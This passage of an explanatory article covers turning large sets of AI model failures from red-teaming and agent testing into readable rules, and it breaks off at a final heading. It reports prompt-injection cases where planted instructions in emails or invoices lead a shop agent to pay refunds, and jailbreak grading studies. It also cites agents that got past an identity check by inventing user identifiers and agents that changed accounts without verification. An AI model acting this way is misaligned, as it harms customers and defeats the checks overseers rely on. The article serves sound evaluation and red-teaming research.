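# Turning large sets of AI model failures into readable, checkable rules

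## What a summary of failures has to deliver

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, fail in ways that developers cannot list in advance, so developers search for failures. In red-teaming, people or programs give a model inputs meant to make it leak private data, give dangerous instructions or ignore the policy of the company that runs it. Automated testing gives the model generated questions and scripted tasks and checks the results. Both methods now find far more failures than anyone can read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attacks produced a policy violation. Summarising failures means replacing a collection that large with a small set of general rules that people can understand and test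 on new cases.

A *failure case* is one recorded input, conversation or run in which a grader judged that the model did something wrong. A *passing case* is a comparable record of acceptable behaviour. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the outcome with a known answer, or a *judge*, which is a second language model with instructions for grading. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and its *trace* is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results from one run. A *failure mode* is a way of failing that many failure cases share. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also requires those cases to share an error mechanism, whatever their inputs are about. A *rule* is a general statement of required or forbidden behaviour, or of when failure occurs, that someone can check on a new case.

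### What pass rates and transcripts leave out

Most tests produce a pass rate, the share of tasks the model got right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that a pass rate leaves out the actions behind each result. A coding agent can fail by making a minor syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of a project's saved code, and both failures count the same in the pass rate.

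The score also mixes inability with unwillingness. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse filter in 30 percent. Two more called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call every turn. A developer would respond to each of these problems differently, and none is good evidence that the model lacked the skill.

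Runs with perfect scores can also contain failures. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's written instructions and has a judge check each run against them. The paper applies it to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got full marks, 48 (83 percent) contained at least one breach of procedure. That percentage overstates the problem, because by far the most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not change the result. Other breaches matter more. The three models in the study had similar pass rates, between 37.5 and 41.4 percent, but only o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customers' identities, which it did seven times.

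The transcripts contain this missing detail, but many of the AI Security Institute's were as long as a novel. A language model can read them instead, but it produces a separate critique of each run, each worded differently. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one part of a system habitually approves whatever another part produces, a critic has to rediscover that fault in every run and describe it in prose that no other program can reuse. A developer needs something that persists from run to run, as a score does, but also names the fault. The documentation for Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a tool that clusters failing transcripts, offers a workable standard. A failure mode should be prevalent (common in the data) and actionable (specific enough for the developer to take a clear next step).

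### Three kinds of summary

Some summaries name a category of inputs on which the model tends to fail. In the red-teaming competition, for example, attackers either typed to the agent directly or planted instructions in material it would read while working, such as a web page or an email. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and planted instructions in 27.1 percent. A developer can use this to decide where to test harder and what to filter. The rates don't show what the agent does wrong after reading the planted text, which may well differ from case to case. Huang and colleagues warn that sorting failures by the subject of the input groups different error mechanisms together.

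A *failure code* is a short name for a failure mode, with a definition and a description of the evidence for it in a trace. One example from Cemri and colleagues is Premature_Reasoning_Truncation, which applies when an agent stops a chain of steps before reaching a final answer. The same code can apply to a chemistry problem or a tax question, but a person or machine still has to decide whether it applies to a given run.

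A rule about the order of steps is narrower and more exact. Sharma and colleagues give the example of verifying a customer's identity before any action that modifies the account. Once every step of a trace has a label, a few lines of code can check such a rule without a judge. These rules can't check anything that the order of steps doesn't capture, such as whether the agent was polite or its answer was true.

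One incident can fit all three kinds of description. Suppose a shop's agent receives an email with instructions to refund a stranger, and it issues the refund. The input falls in the category of planted instructions, the run might get a code such as "skipped verification", and the trace breaks the rule that verification comes before account changes. Which description helps most depends on whether the developer can change the filter on incoming email, the agent's instructions, or the software that carries out the refund.

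### A running example

The methods are easier to compare on a small example, a shop's customer-service agent that must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. A short symbol, called an *event*, stands for each step of a run. The five events are "lookup" (the agent retrieves the order), "verify" (it checks the customer's identity), "confirm" (it asks the customer to confirm the request), "refund" and "close".

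| Run | Outcome | Events in order |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | fail | lookup, refund, close |
| F2 | fail | lookup, confirm, refund, close |
| F3 | fail | lookup, refund, verify, close |
| P1 | pass | verify, lookup, refund, close |
| P2 | pass | lookup, verify, confirm, refund, close |
| P3 | pass | verify, lookup, close |
| P4 | pass | lookup, confirm, close |

F3 is the awkward failure because the agent does verify the customer, but only after paying out the money. P4 is the awkward pass, since the agent never verifies anyone, which is acceptable because it pays nothing out. The policy is given here only so that readers can judge what each method produces from the traces. In practice, a developer may have only the outcomes and thousands of traces, each with dozens of events.

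### Five tests of a good rule

*Coverage* is the share of failure cases that a rule accounts for. A *false alarm* is a passing case that the rule wrongly flags. High coverage is easy to get if false alarms do not matter. "Any run with a refund fails" covers all three failures in the table, but it also flags two passing runs, P1 and P2. The narrower rule, "a run fails if it has a refund and no verification anywhere", flags none of the four passing runs but misses F3. The choice between them depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. When a human auditor reviews flagged runs, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but when software uses the rule to block refunds, a false alarm denies an honest customer a refund.

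The third test is generality. A rule has to hold on cases outside the sample, because it can get every recorded case right and still be wrong. The rule "a run fails if it has a refund and 'verify' is not among its first two events" is short, any program could check it, and it sorts all seven traces correctly. But it flags the run lookup, confirm, verify, refund, close, which obeys the shop's policy, and it misses the run refund, verify, close, which breaks the policy. The rule depends on where "verify" happened to appear in a small sample. Only new traces or somebody who knows the business can reveal the error.

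Readability, the fourth test, suffers whenever a developer repairs a rule by adding exceptions. Adding the clause "or if the run is exactly lookup, refund, verify, close" to the tighter refund rule above would give it full coverage, but only by copying F3 into the rule. A few dozen such clauses would just restate the original failures. A long list of rules is also hard to read, even if each rule is clear. For the airline tasks alone, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent says and 36 about its workflow, and Sharma and colleagues expect "alert fatigue" if a tool reports every small breach alongside the serious ones. *RIMRULE* (2026) describes one way to balance coverage and readability. Its method drafts a candidate rule from each failing trace separately, then prunes the candidates by minimum description length, a criterion that penalizes each extra rule for its length.

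The fifth test is whether a rule has a defined checking procedure, so that two people who apply it to the same run should reach the same verdict for the same reason. "Take proper care with payments" arguably covers every failure in the table, but nobody could say with confidence whether P2 satisfies it. A forbidden pair of tool calls is much easier to check, because a program can scan the trace for it. Many useful rules lie between these extremes. For example, one of the airline rules forbids subjective recommendations or comments, which only a reader can recognise, so the procedure has to be a judge with written criteria. That can work tolerably well. When people rechecked 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged, they upheld all 13, though this is a small sample from a single domain and is little evidence about the violations that the judge missed. Judging costs about two cents a trace,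 so checking 62,000 traces of similar length would cost roughly $1,200. Demanding exactness can also reduce coverage, because a developer who accepts only rules that a program can check will leave out failures in what the agent said.

A rule that does well on all five may still be a poor remedy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites an experiment with agents that carry out customers' transactions. Even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes, sometimes inventing user identifiers to get past the identity check. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, but it suggests that showing a rule describes a set of failures correctly does not establish that enforcing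 it will make the agent behave well.

### Where the idea of mining rules comes from

Inferring rules of behaviour from recorded runs, known as *specification mining*, is older than language models. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus set out to recover the unwritten protocols that programs must follow when they use a software library. For example, to accept network connections, a program has to create a socket (its end of the connection), prepare it, accept callers and finally close it. Their tool recorded the calls that running programs made and condensed the frequent patterns into a *state machine*, a diagram of situations and the steps that lead from one to the next. The method assumes that "common behavior is often correct behavior", so a bug shows up as a rare departure from the pattern. They tested it by looking for a rule about copying and pasting in programs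 for X11, a window system. The resulting state machine had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the rule in the English manual. They also found two programs with bugs and three that departed from the rule harmlessly. But the tool could not find the rule when it learned from all the programs at once, because too many of the few available traces contained violations, and an expert had to help it sort good traces from bad.

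A research field grew from this. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, count 110 relevant papers on hardware and software. Most concern temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, or notations of similar power. The same problem now arises with AI agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, and Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, note that nobody writes down the structure those steps follow. The traces still suit mining rather well because an agent has a limited set of tools. Across twelve public datasets, between 6 and 42 distinct events were enough to describe every run. Dantas and colleagues identify writing correct specifications as the bottleneck in making agents safe, since it takes expert effort that does not scale, and they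 call automated mining of safety rules "nascent". By November 2026 there was enough work on agent records for a survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), to treat mining as a separate stage that comes after traces are recorded and structured.

One part of the 2002 recipe, treating common behaviour as correct, does not carry over to AI agents. In 128 of the 140 Claude runs that Sharma and colleagues examined, the agent broke the instruction against combining a message with a tool call. A miner that relied on frequency would have learned the violation as the rule. Agents can make the same mistake in most runs, so frequency alone cannot separate good conduct from bad. The miner also needs runs labelled as passed or failed. *SkillSentry* (2026), for example, describes a system that draws its failure patterns from both successful and failed traces.

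## Preparing the evidence: labels, passing cases and duplicates

A developer cannot determine the rule from failure cases alone. In the running example, the rule "any run fails" covers F1, F2 and F3, and no further failure could contradict it. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem formally in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. The formula "true" fits every set of examples, and so does a single-state machine that accepts everything. At the other extreme, a list of the recorded failures also fits them, but it cannot be used to predict whether a new run will fail. The developer needs some basis for choosing a rule between these extremes.

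### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that more failures would not help, at least in an idealised setting. His paper is about learning languages, but he defines a language as any set of finite sequences of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet, so the set of all runs that break the shop's refund policy is one. The learner receives a *text*, an endless series of members of the set, in any order and with repeats allowed, in which every member appears at least once. After each item, the learner guesses which set the items come from. It identifies the set "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. To learn a class of sets, it must identify every set in the class from every possible text. Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class containing all the finite sets and at least one infinite set (Johnson, 2004, *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*).

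For any learner, the proof constructs a sequence of runs that makes it fail. Let S1 contain only the run "lookup, refund, close". Let S2 add the run with two lookups before the refund, S3 the run with three, and so on, and let S∞ contain the runs with any number of lookups. An adversary shows the learner runs from S1 until it settles on S1, then adds runs from S2 until it settles on S2, and so on. If the learner settles on each set in turn, it changes its guess forever on a proper text for S∞, so it never identifies S∞. If it guesses S∞ early and keeps that guess, the adversary stops adding longer runs and the guess stays wrong. Extra memory or a cleverer strategy doesn't help, because the argument covers every function from data to guesses.

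The theorem applies to state machines because the sets of runs they can describe include all the finite sets and many infinite ones. Roy and colleagues extend the point to temporal-logic formulas on finite traces. The obstacle disappears if each example is labeled as belonging to the set or not. Gold called a source of such labeled examples an *informant* and proved that it makes all the state-machine languages learnable, along with much larger classes.

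This theorem has limited practical relevance for a developer because it requires exact identification under every ordering of the data, including hostile ones. Johnson concludes that it has little direct bearing on how children learn to speak. It also doesn't rule out learning narrower classes. If the developer caps the size of a rule, only finitely many candidates remain, and a learner that always guesses a smallest set consistent with the data will succeed in the limit. Roy and colleagues combine a size cap with a preference for the tightest fit. But someone has to choose the cap, and a real collection of failures is finite and patchy.

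Passing cases eliminate candidate rules more directly. P1 refutes "any run fails", and P4 refutes "any run without verification fails". In real traces, the eliminated rules can look convincing. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents retry a failed tool after about 47 percent of tool errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeds. Someone reading only failures would see frequent retries and report them as a failure mode. *Scalable Statistical Root Cause Analysis on App Telemetry* (2020) describes *Minesweeper*, Facebook's tool for tracing bugs in phone apps. The tool compares buggy sessions with a control group of sessions without the bug, because the most frequent patterns in buggy sessions need not be distinctive of the bug.

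### Choosing passing cases

The best passing case differs from a failure only in what made that run fail. For F3 (lookup, refund, verify, close), an ideal partner would be the run lookup, verify, refund, close. Both runs contain the same events the same number of times, so only a rule about order can tell them apart. ProbeLLM, the tool from Huang and colleagues, also pairs failures with passing cases.

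For agents, the obvious way to get such a partner is to run the same model on the same task again, but repeated runs often all succeed or all fail. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of scientific programming tasks, 28 percent of the combinations of model and task produced both a success and a failure within three attempts. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes eight runs on each of 150 tasks. Of these tasks, 77 succeeded every time, 28 never succeeded, and 45 had mixed results. When a task has both a successful and a failed run, a model can compare the two directly. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for identifying the earliest decision at which the runs diverged and the general rule behind the difference.

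When no such pair exists, the developer has to accept a looser match. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes two options for coding agents. Comparing one agent's successes and failures on different tasks holds the agent's ability fixed but lets difficulty vary. Comparing different agents on one task does the reverse.

Comparing failed and successful runs can be misleading if they are not matched for task difficulty. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the test set. However, harder tasks both take longer and fail more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for task difficulty in an analysis of 9,374 runs, summarised in *Failure as a Process* (2026), the correlation between run length and failure reversed. A rule that treats long runs as failing could therefore be wrong,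 and a step limit based on the raw figures could cut off runs that were doing necessary work.

Topic causes similar trouble in red-teaming, because researchers often take the two groups from different places. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists widely used datasets of only malicious prompts, such as AdvBench with 520 harmful requests, and one dataset of 1,000 prompts with no malicious ones. A classifier trained on a mix of such datasets can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A rule-writing model can make the same mistake, for instance by reporting that the target fails on short imperative requests when one dataset's prompts happen to be written that way.

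A passing label also has to match the behaviour the rule describes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, found at least one deviation or loop in 663 of 1,294 successful runs. All 1,294 can serve as passing cases for a rule about why tasks fail, but about half would be mislabelled for a rule about orderly conduct, so the developer would have to grade conduct separately.

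### Errors in the labels

Unlike Gold's learner, which receives only correct labels, a developer receives many wrong ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

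They then measured how much the results depend on the grader. They ran AdvBench's 520 requests against two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to the request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses under written criteria, and eight automated evaluators from the reviewed papers graded the same responses. The attack's success rate was 4.2 percent for Llama-2 and 5.0 percent for Llama-3 under the human labels, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. All eight evaluators rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes in the human labels, so a developer who discarded disputed cases would lose most of the real failures.

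The classifiers' mistakes followed patterns, which matters more for rules than for rates. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Anyone summarising these "failures" would conclude that the model misbehaves when asked about explosives, when it had correctly refused. The HarmBench classifier erred the other way and missed 14 successful attacks on Llama-3 involving fake news or fake reviews, enough to hide a failure mode entirely. The human labels come from a single annotator and may themselves be wrong, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is an error under any definition.

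Newer judges still disagree about what is harmful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five current models to judge 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5 percent of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0 percent harmful. The study counts an attempt as a jailbreak only when at least four of the five judges agree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators with human labels and found that the methods that agreed most closely with the labels structure the judgment instead of asking for one overall verdict.

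Even a good judge can fill a collection with false failures when real ones are rare. If a share *p* of attempts truly succeed, the judge reports a share

*p* × (true-positive rate) + (1 − *p*) × (false-positive rate).

Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 attack attempts succeed, and the judge catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It reports 45 real failures and about 48 false ones. The judge's error rates can also differ between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems with the same true success rate have measured rates of 0.46 and 0.6. Before looking for rules, a developer should therefore reread a sample of failures and a sample of passes by hand, separately for each model and type of attack.

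### Why red-teaming counts are not frequencies

An adaptive red-teaming program starts from seed prompts, scores the responses and then tries variations of the prompts that scored well. The number of failures of a given kind therefore depends on where the program searched most. If the scorer wrongly gives high scores to some kind of response, the search will collect examples of that too.

Suppose a search against the shop's agent yields 1,000 failures, and 800 of them descend from one seed, an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a refund. The other 200 come from 40 seeds, five from each. Rule A is "the agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices" and covers the 800. Rule B is "the agent skips verification when the customer claims to be in a hurry" and covers 150 failures from 30 of the other seeds. The search made 4,000 attempts with the invoice seed and 50 with each of the others.

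| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failure cases | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Share of seeds | 1 of 41 (2%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Failures per attempt | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) |

Hidden instructions look like nearly the whole problem when failures are counted by case, but they are only one of 41 findings when counted by seed. The count by seed shows that hurried customers are the broader weakness. The invoice attack succeeds twice as often per attempt, but the search had 4,000 tries to refine it. None of these three measures shows how often either failure happens with real customers. Most customers will never send a doctored invoice, although a fraudster who learns the trick may send only those. Measuring how often each failure happens requires a sample of ordinary traffic.

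So the developer should record which seed each case descends from, give every seed the same total weight (each invoice case then counts for 1/800), and read a few cases from each seed. Weighting by seed is imperfect, because one tester may have written ten seeds that paraphrase the same idea, and after many generations a seed's descendants can show a different failure.

Fixed test sets have a version of the same bias. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) looked at 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9 percent had arrived through the response of an online service rather than a local file. But 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the figure mostly reflects the mix of tasks in the test set rather than how agents behave.

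Removing repetition can also make traces more useful to developers. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes STRACE, a system that rewrites an agent's instructions based on its failures. It clusters failed runs by the severity of their errors and the path they took through the agent's components, then keeps a few from each cluster. Without that filter, the agent with rewritten instructions had a success rate of 46 percent instead of 56, and the process cost $8.45 instead of $2.96.

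### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A long trace includes a lot besides the failure, and the visible error may come well after the mistake that caused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents counts the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves the correct table at step 12, another overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. Researchers usually define the *decisive step* as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is step 16.

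STRACE looks for the origin of an error by working backwards. A language model first reads the agent's source code and maps which components use the output of which others, and which decide what runs next. The system follows those links back from the visible error and discards every step that could not have influenced it. A model then reads the remaining steps and picks the point where the run first departed from the intended logic. In one set of 25 traces, this moved the blame to an earlier component in 12. Chang and colleagues did not check those 12 against human labels. Leaving out the backward search lowered the agent's final success rate only from 56 to 54 percent. The method also requires access to the agent's code.

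Language models have become much better at finding the decisive step in a failed run, as measured against human labels, but they are still unreliable on long runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When test set and tried three methods: showing a model the whole log, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it. The best method found the decisive step in 14.2 percent of cases, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). By October 2026, Deng and colleagues had reached 52.7 percent on the same test set. They reached 80.3 percent on runs in which researchers had inserted an error, but those runs are short, averaging about seven or eight steps, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

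The runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) are closer to current practice. The benchmark contains 1,140 naturally failed runs, averaging 156 steps each. The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2 percent of runs. The researchers' own method found it in 24.1 percent, and came within five steps in 37.4 percent. Stronger models helped only a little, with a best result of 31.5 percent on a 200-run subset.

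Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because many failed runs probably have no single decisive step. When two people annotated the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and in 38.1 percent of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, three judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 3 of 57 runs. Models also tend to find a fault because they were asked for one. In the same paper, the GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had included as decoys. Any developer who uses a judge this way can easily add decoys.

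Asking the judge to keep looking helps on very long logs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, found that judges settle early on a plausible cause. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 over several turns to challenge its answer and read parts of the log it had not examined, its score for naming the root cause rose from 0.471 to 0.608 (1 is perfect). For GPT-5.5, simply asking it to reconsider worked equally well. On short logs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, the extra turns often turned right answers into wrong ones.

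Reading a trace can't show whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that showing causation requires an experiment in which developers restore the agent and its surroundings to that step, change only the suspected item in its history, and let it continue. Developers also need to check that the restoration works. In the paper's tests with simulated tool failures, runs from identical snapshots diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a low failure rate and 20 of 24 at a higher one, because the snapshots had not saved the position of the random-number generator. Most developers won't run this experiment for thousands of failures. They can instead treat a judge's answer as a hint about where to read first and keep the whole trace for mining, since cutting it down to the suspected step would often remove the real mistake.

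### Splitting by task or seed

A developer has to hold back some cases to test the rules, but drawing them at random fails when cases are related. If the developer draws 200 of the 1,000 failures above at random, about 160 will descend from the invoice seed, and about 640 near-copies will remain in the working set. A rule that only repeats the invoice's wording would then cover about 80 percent of the test failures.

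Drawing whole seeds avoids this. The developer might hold back 12 of the 41 seeds with all their descendants, so that the invoice family falls entirely on one side. For agents, the unit is the task, so all runs of a task, passing or failing, stay on the same side. Otherwise a rule can score well just by identifying a hard task, perhaps from a file name that appears only there. When the cases come from several datasets, holding back one entire dataset is an even tougher test.

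The cases have to be split before anyone writes a rule, browses the cases for ideas or decides which events to record. Otherwise, these steps carry information from the test cases into the rules. If the invoice seed is not among the 12 held back, those 12 seeds contain 60 failures. Any estimate of a rule's accuracy has to allow for the fact that these failures are closer to 12 independent observations than to 60.

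## Grouping failures and describing each group in words

The simplest kind of rule is a plain English sentence that describes what a group of failures has in common. Some researchers group similar failures first, then have a language model describe each group. Others start with candidate descriptions and check which ones fit the failures but not the passing cases.

### Grouping by error as well as topic

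Software usually groups texts by their *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a developer embeds only the prompts, the failures group by subject, because a prompt contains nothing about the error that followed. Suppose one customer asks the shop's agent for a refund on a kettle, and the agent pays without verifying the customer. A second asks for a refund on a toaster, and the agent verifies the customer but pays twice. A third asks for a new address on an account, and the agent changes it without verifying the customer. The kettle refund and the address change share an error, but the prompt embeddings would group the kettle refund with the toaster refund.

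ProbeLLM, the tool from Huang and colleagues, adds the missing information before it computes the embedding. It works on questions with known answers and turns the failures into modes in five steps:

1. A language model (GPT-5.2) compares the wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the error description, joined into one text, into a single list of numbers, which serves as a point in space.
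3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, finds regions where many points lie close together. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves isolated points out as "noise".
4. For each cluster, the program picks a few central failures (three, for example) and some boundary failures from the edge. It pairs each boundary failure with the nearest question that the model answered correctly.
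5. A language model reads the central failures and the pairs, then states the shared weakness.

The central failures show the typical error, and the pairs show where it stops occurring. A model that read only failures in multi-step binary arithmetic might write "fails at arithmetic", but a correct answer to an ordinary sum would show that this description is too broad. For clusters below a size threshold, the describing model reads all the failures but no correct answers, so it can't check its description this way.

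The question is still half of the embedded text, so topic strongly influences the grouping. Huang and colleagues don't compare their results with embeddings of the question alone, and the failure modes they print still sound like academic subjects. One concerns database design, another concerns 32-bit arithmetic, and a third, found in GPT-5.2, concerns hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy.

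### How well the groups hold up

Five annotators, all computer science students, checked the results. In one test, they saw five failures, four from one cluster and an intruder from another. They identified the intruder 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also rated the descriptions on five-point scales, giving them an average of 4.27 for faithfulness to the evidence, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness. The paper does not state how many clusters they judged.

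These scores are weaker evidence than they look. If four failures are about databases and the fifth is about spectroscopy, the subject alone identifies the intruder, even if the other four share no error. The annotators who rated the descriptions saw representative failures but no correct answers, so they couldn't notice when a description also fit questions the model gets right.

Many failures also get no description because HDBSCAN leaves them outside every cluster. It left out 31.7 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's failures and 50.5 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so even perfect descriptions would cover only about half to two thirds of the failures. On a small Llama model, ProbeLLM left out 37.0 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for AutoDetect and 77.2 percent for PAIR, two earlier methods. Developers should still read some of the unclustered failures, because an isolated failure can be serious.

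Cluster membership depends on the settings too. Huang and colleagues varied the smallest permitted cluster from 3 to 15 failures, and how crowded a region must be to count as dense. They took every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting and measured how often the pair stayed together across all settings. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The paper calls this "consistently high", which seems fair for 0.82 but less so for 0.55, which means that pairs stayed together in barely more than half of the settings on average. This is partly because raising the minimum size causes small clusters to be reclassified as noise.

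Reading much into the number of clusters is therefore risky. ProbeLLM found 16 clusters for GPT-3.5 Turbo and five for GPT-5.2, and Huang and colleagues suggest that whole categories of error are disappearing in newer models. But the error rate also fell, from 75 to 29 percent. With 100 questions for each of four test sets, the older model had about 300 failures and the newer one 116, or about 19 and 23 failures per cluster. The smaller number of failures could therefore explain most of the drop in clusters.

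### Proposing a description and scoring it

Starting from descriptions avoids the clustering settings and uses every passing case. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out the basic method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. Given two sets of texts, they look for a description that is true more often of one set than of the other. GPT-3 could read only a few texts at once, so they split the work between two models. GPT-3 was the *proposer*, which read five texts from each set and completed a sentence about how the sets differ. Repeating this with different samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the *verifier*, judged each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, by answering whether the description fit one text better than the other.

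The score is the share of pairs in which the description fits the text from the correct set better than the other text. The verifier judges each pair in both orders, and a pair counts as half if its two answers favour neither text. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the running example, the three failures and four passes make 12 pairs.

| Description | Failures it fits | Passes it fits | Score |
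|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never verifies the customer | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.71 |
| The agent pays a refund | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| The agent pays a refund to a customer it has not yet verified | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |

A proposer that happened to read only F1, F2 and P1 would probably suggest the first description. Only checking it against more examples reveals that it misses F3 and wrongly fits P4.

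Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 text-classification tasks for which people had already described the difference between the two classes. They counted a success when one of the system's top five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one. With the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the proposer, the system succeeded on 7 percent of tasks without the verifier and on 31 percent (17 of 54) when the verifier scored the descriptions. Training the proposer for the task raised this to 61 percent, and a larger proposer raised it to 76 percent. Current models can read far more than five cases at once, but a developer still needs the scoring step to find out how many failures and passes each description fits.

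The descriptions can also show that a comparison was badly chosen. Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can recognise subjective sentences. The system described the difference between the dataset's two classes as film reviews versus plot summaries, which is how the dataset's creators built it. A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), uses a stated goal to guide the search.

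### Finding candidates with sparse autoencoders

Scoring with a language model gets expensive on a large collection. Checking 60 descriptions against each of the 62,000 successful attacks in the red-teaming competition would take about 3.7 million judgements. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) reduces the cost by choosing what to describe before using any language model.

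One method trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that turns each text's embedding into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Many of these features match a concept a person would recognise, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". A regression then selects the features that best predict an outcome, which for a developer would be whether the case failed. For each selected feature, a language model reads ten texts in which the feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, and describes the difference. It does this several times, and the program keeps the description that best predicts the feature's strength on 200 texts.

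A name can be a poor match for its feature, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this costs. Let *S* be the difference in failure rate between cases with a property and cases without it. Then

*S*(description) ≥ *S*(feature) − (1 − *m*) / *q*.

Here *m* is the share of cases fitting the description in which the feature is active, or the share of cases with the feature active that fit the description, whichever is lower. The divisor *q* is the share of all cases without the feature or the share that the description does not fit, whichever is smaller. Suppose cases with a feature fail 60 percent of the time and other cases fail 20 percent of the time, so *S*(feature) is 0.40. If *m* is 0.85 and *q* is 0.90, the penalty is about 0.17, and failure rates still differ by at least 0.23 between cases that fit the description and cases that don't. If *m* is only 0.60, the penalty is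 0.44, which exceeds *S*(feature), so the formula no longer guarantees that the description predicts failure.

On three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 descriptions were statistically significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for any of the three rival methods. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. But the datasets contained news headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, not AI model failures. The smallest had 8,800 pairs of headlines for training, and a few hundred failures may be too few to learn useful features from.

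There is some evidence that the approach also works on AI output. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* used it to compare several models' responses and found, among other things, that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. Sparse autoencoders have done badly on other jobs, but Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the poor results come from attempts to act on concepts researchers already knew. They consider the technique much better at discovering unknown concepts. A developer could reasonably use it to suggest failure modes nobody had thought of, and use a judge with written criteria to count the familiar ones.

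### Searching over categories of queries

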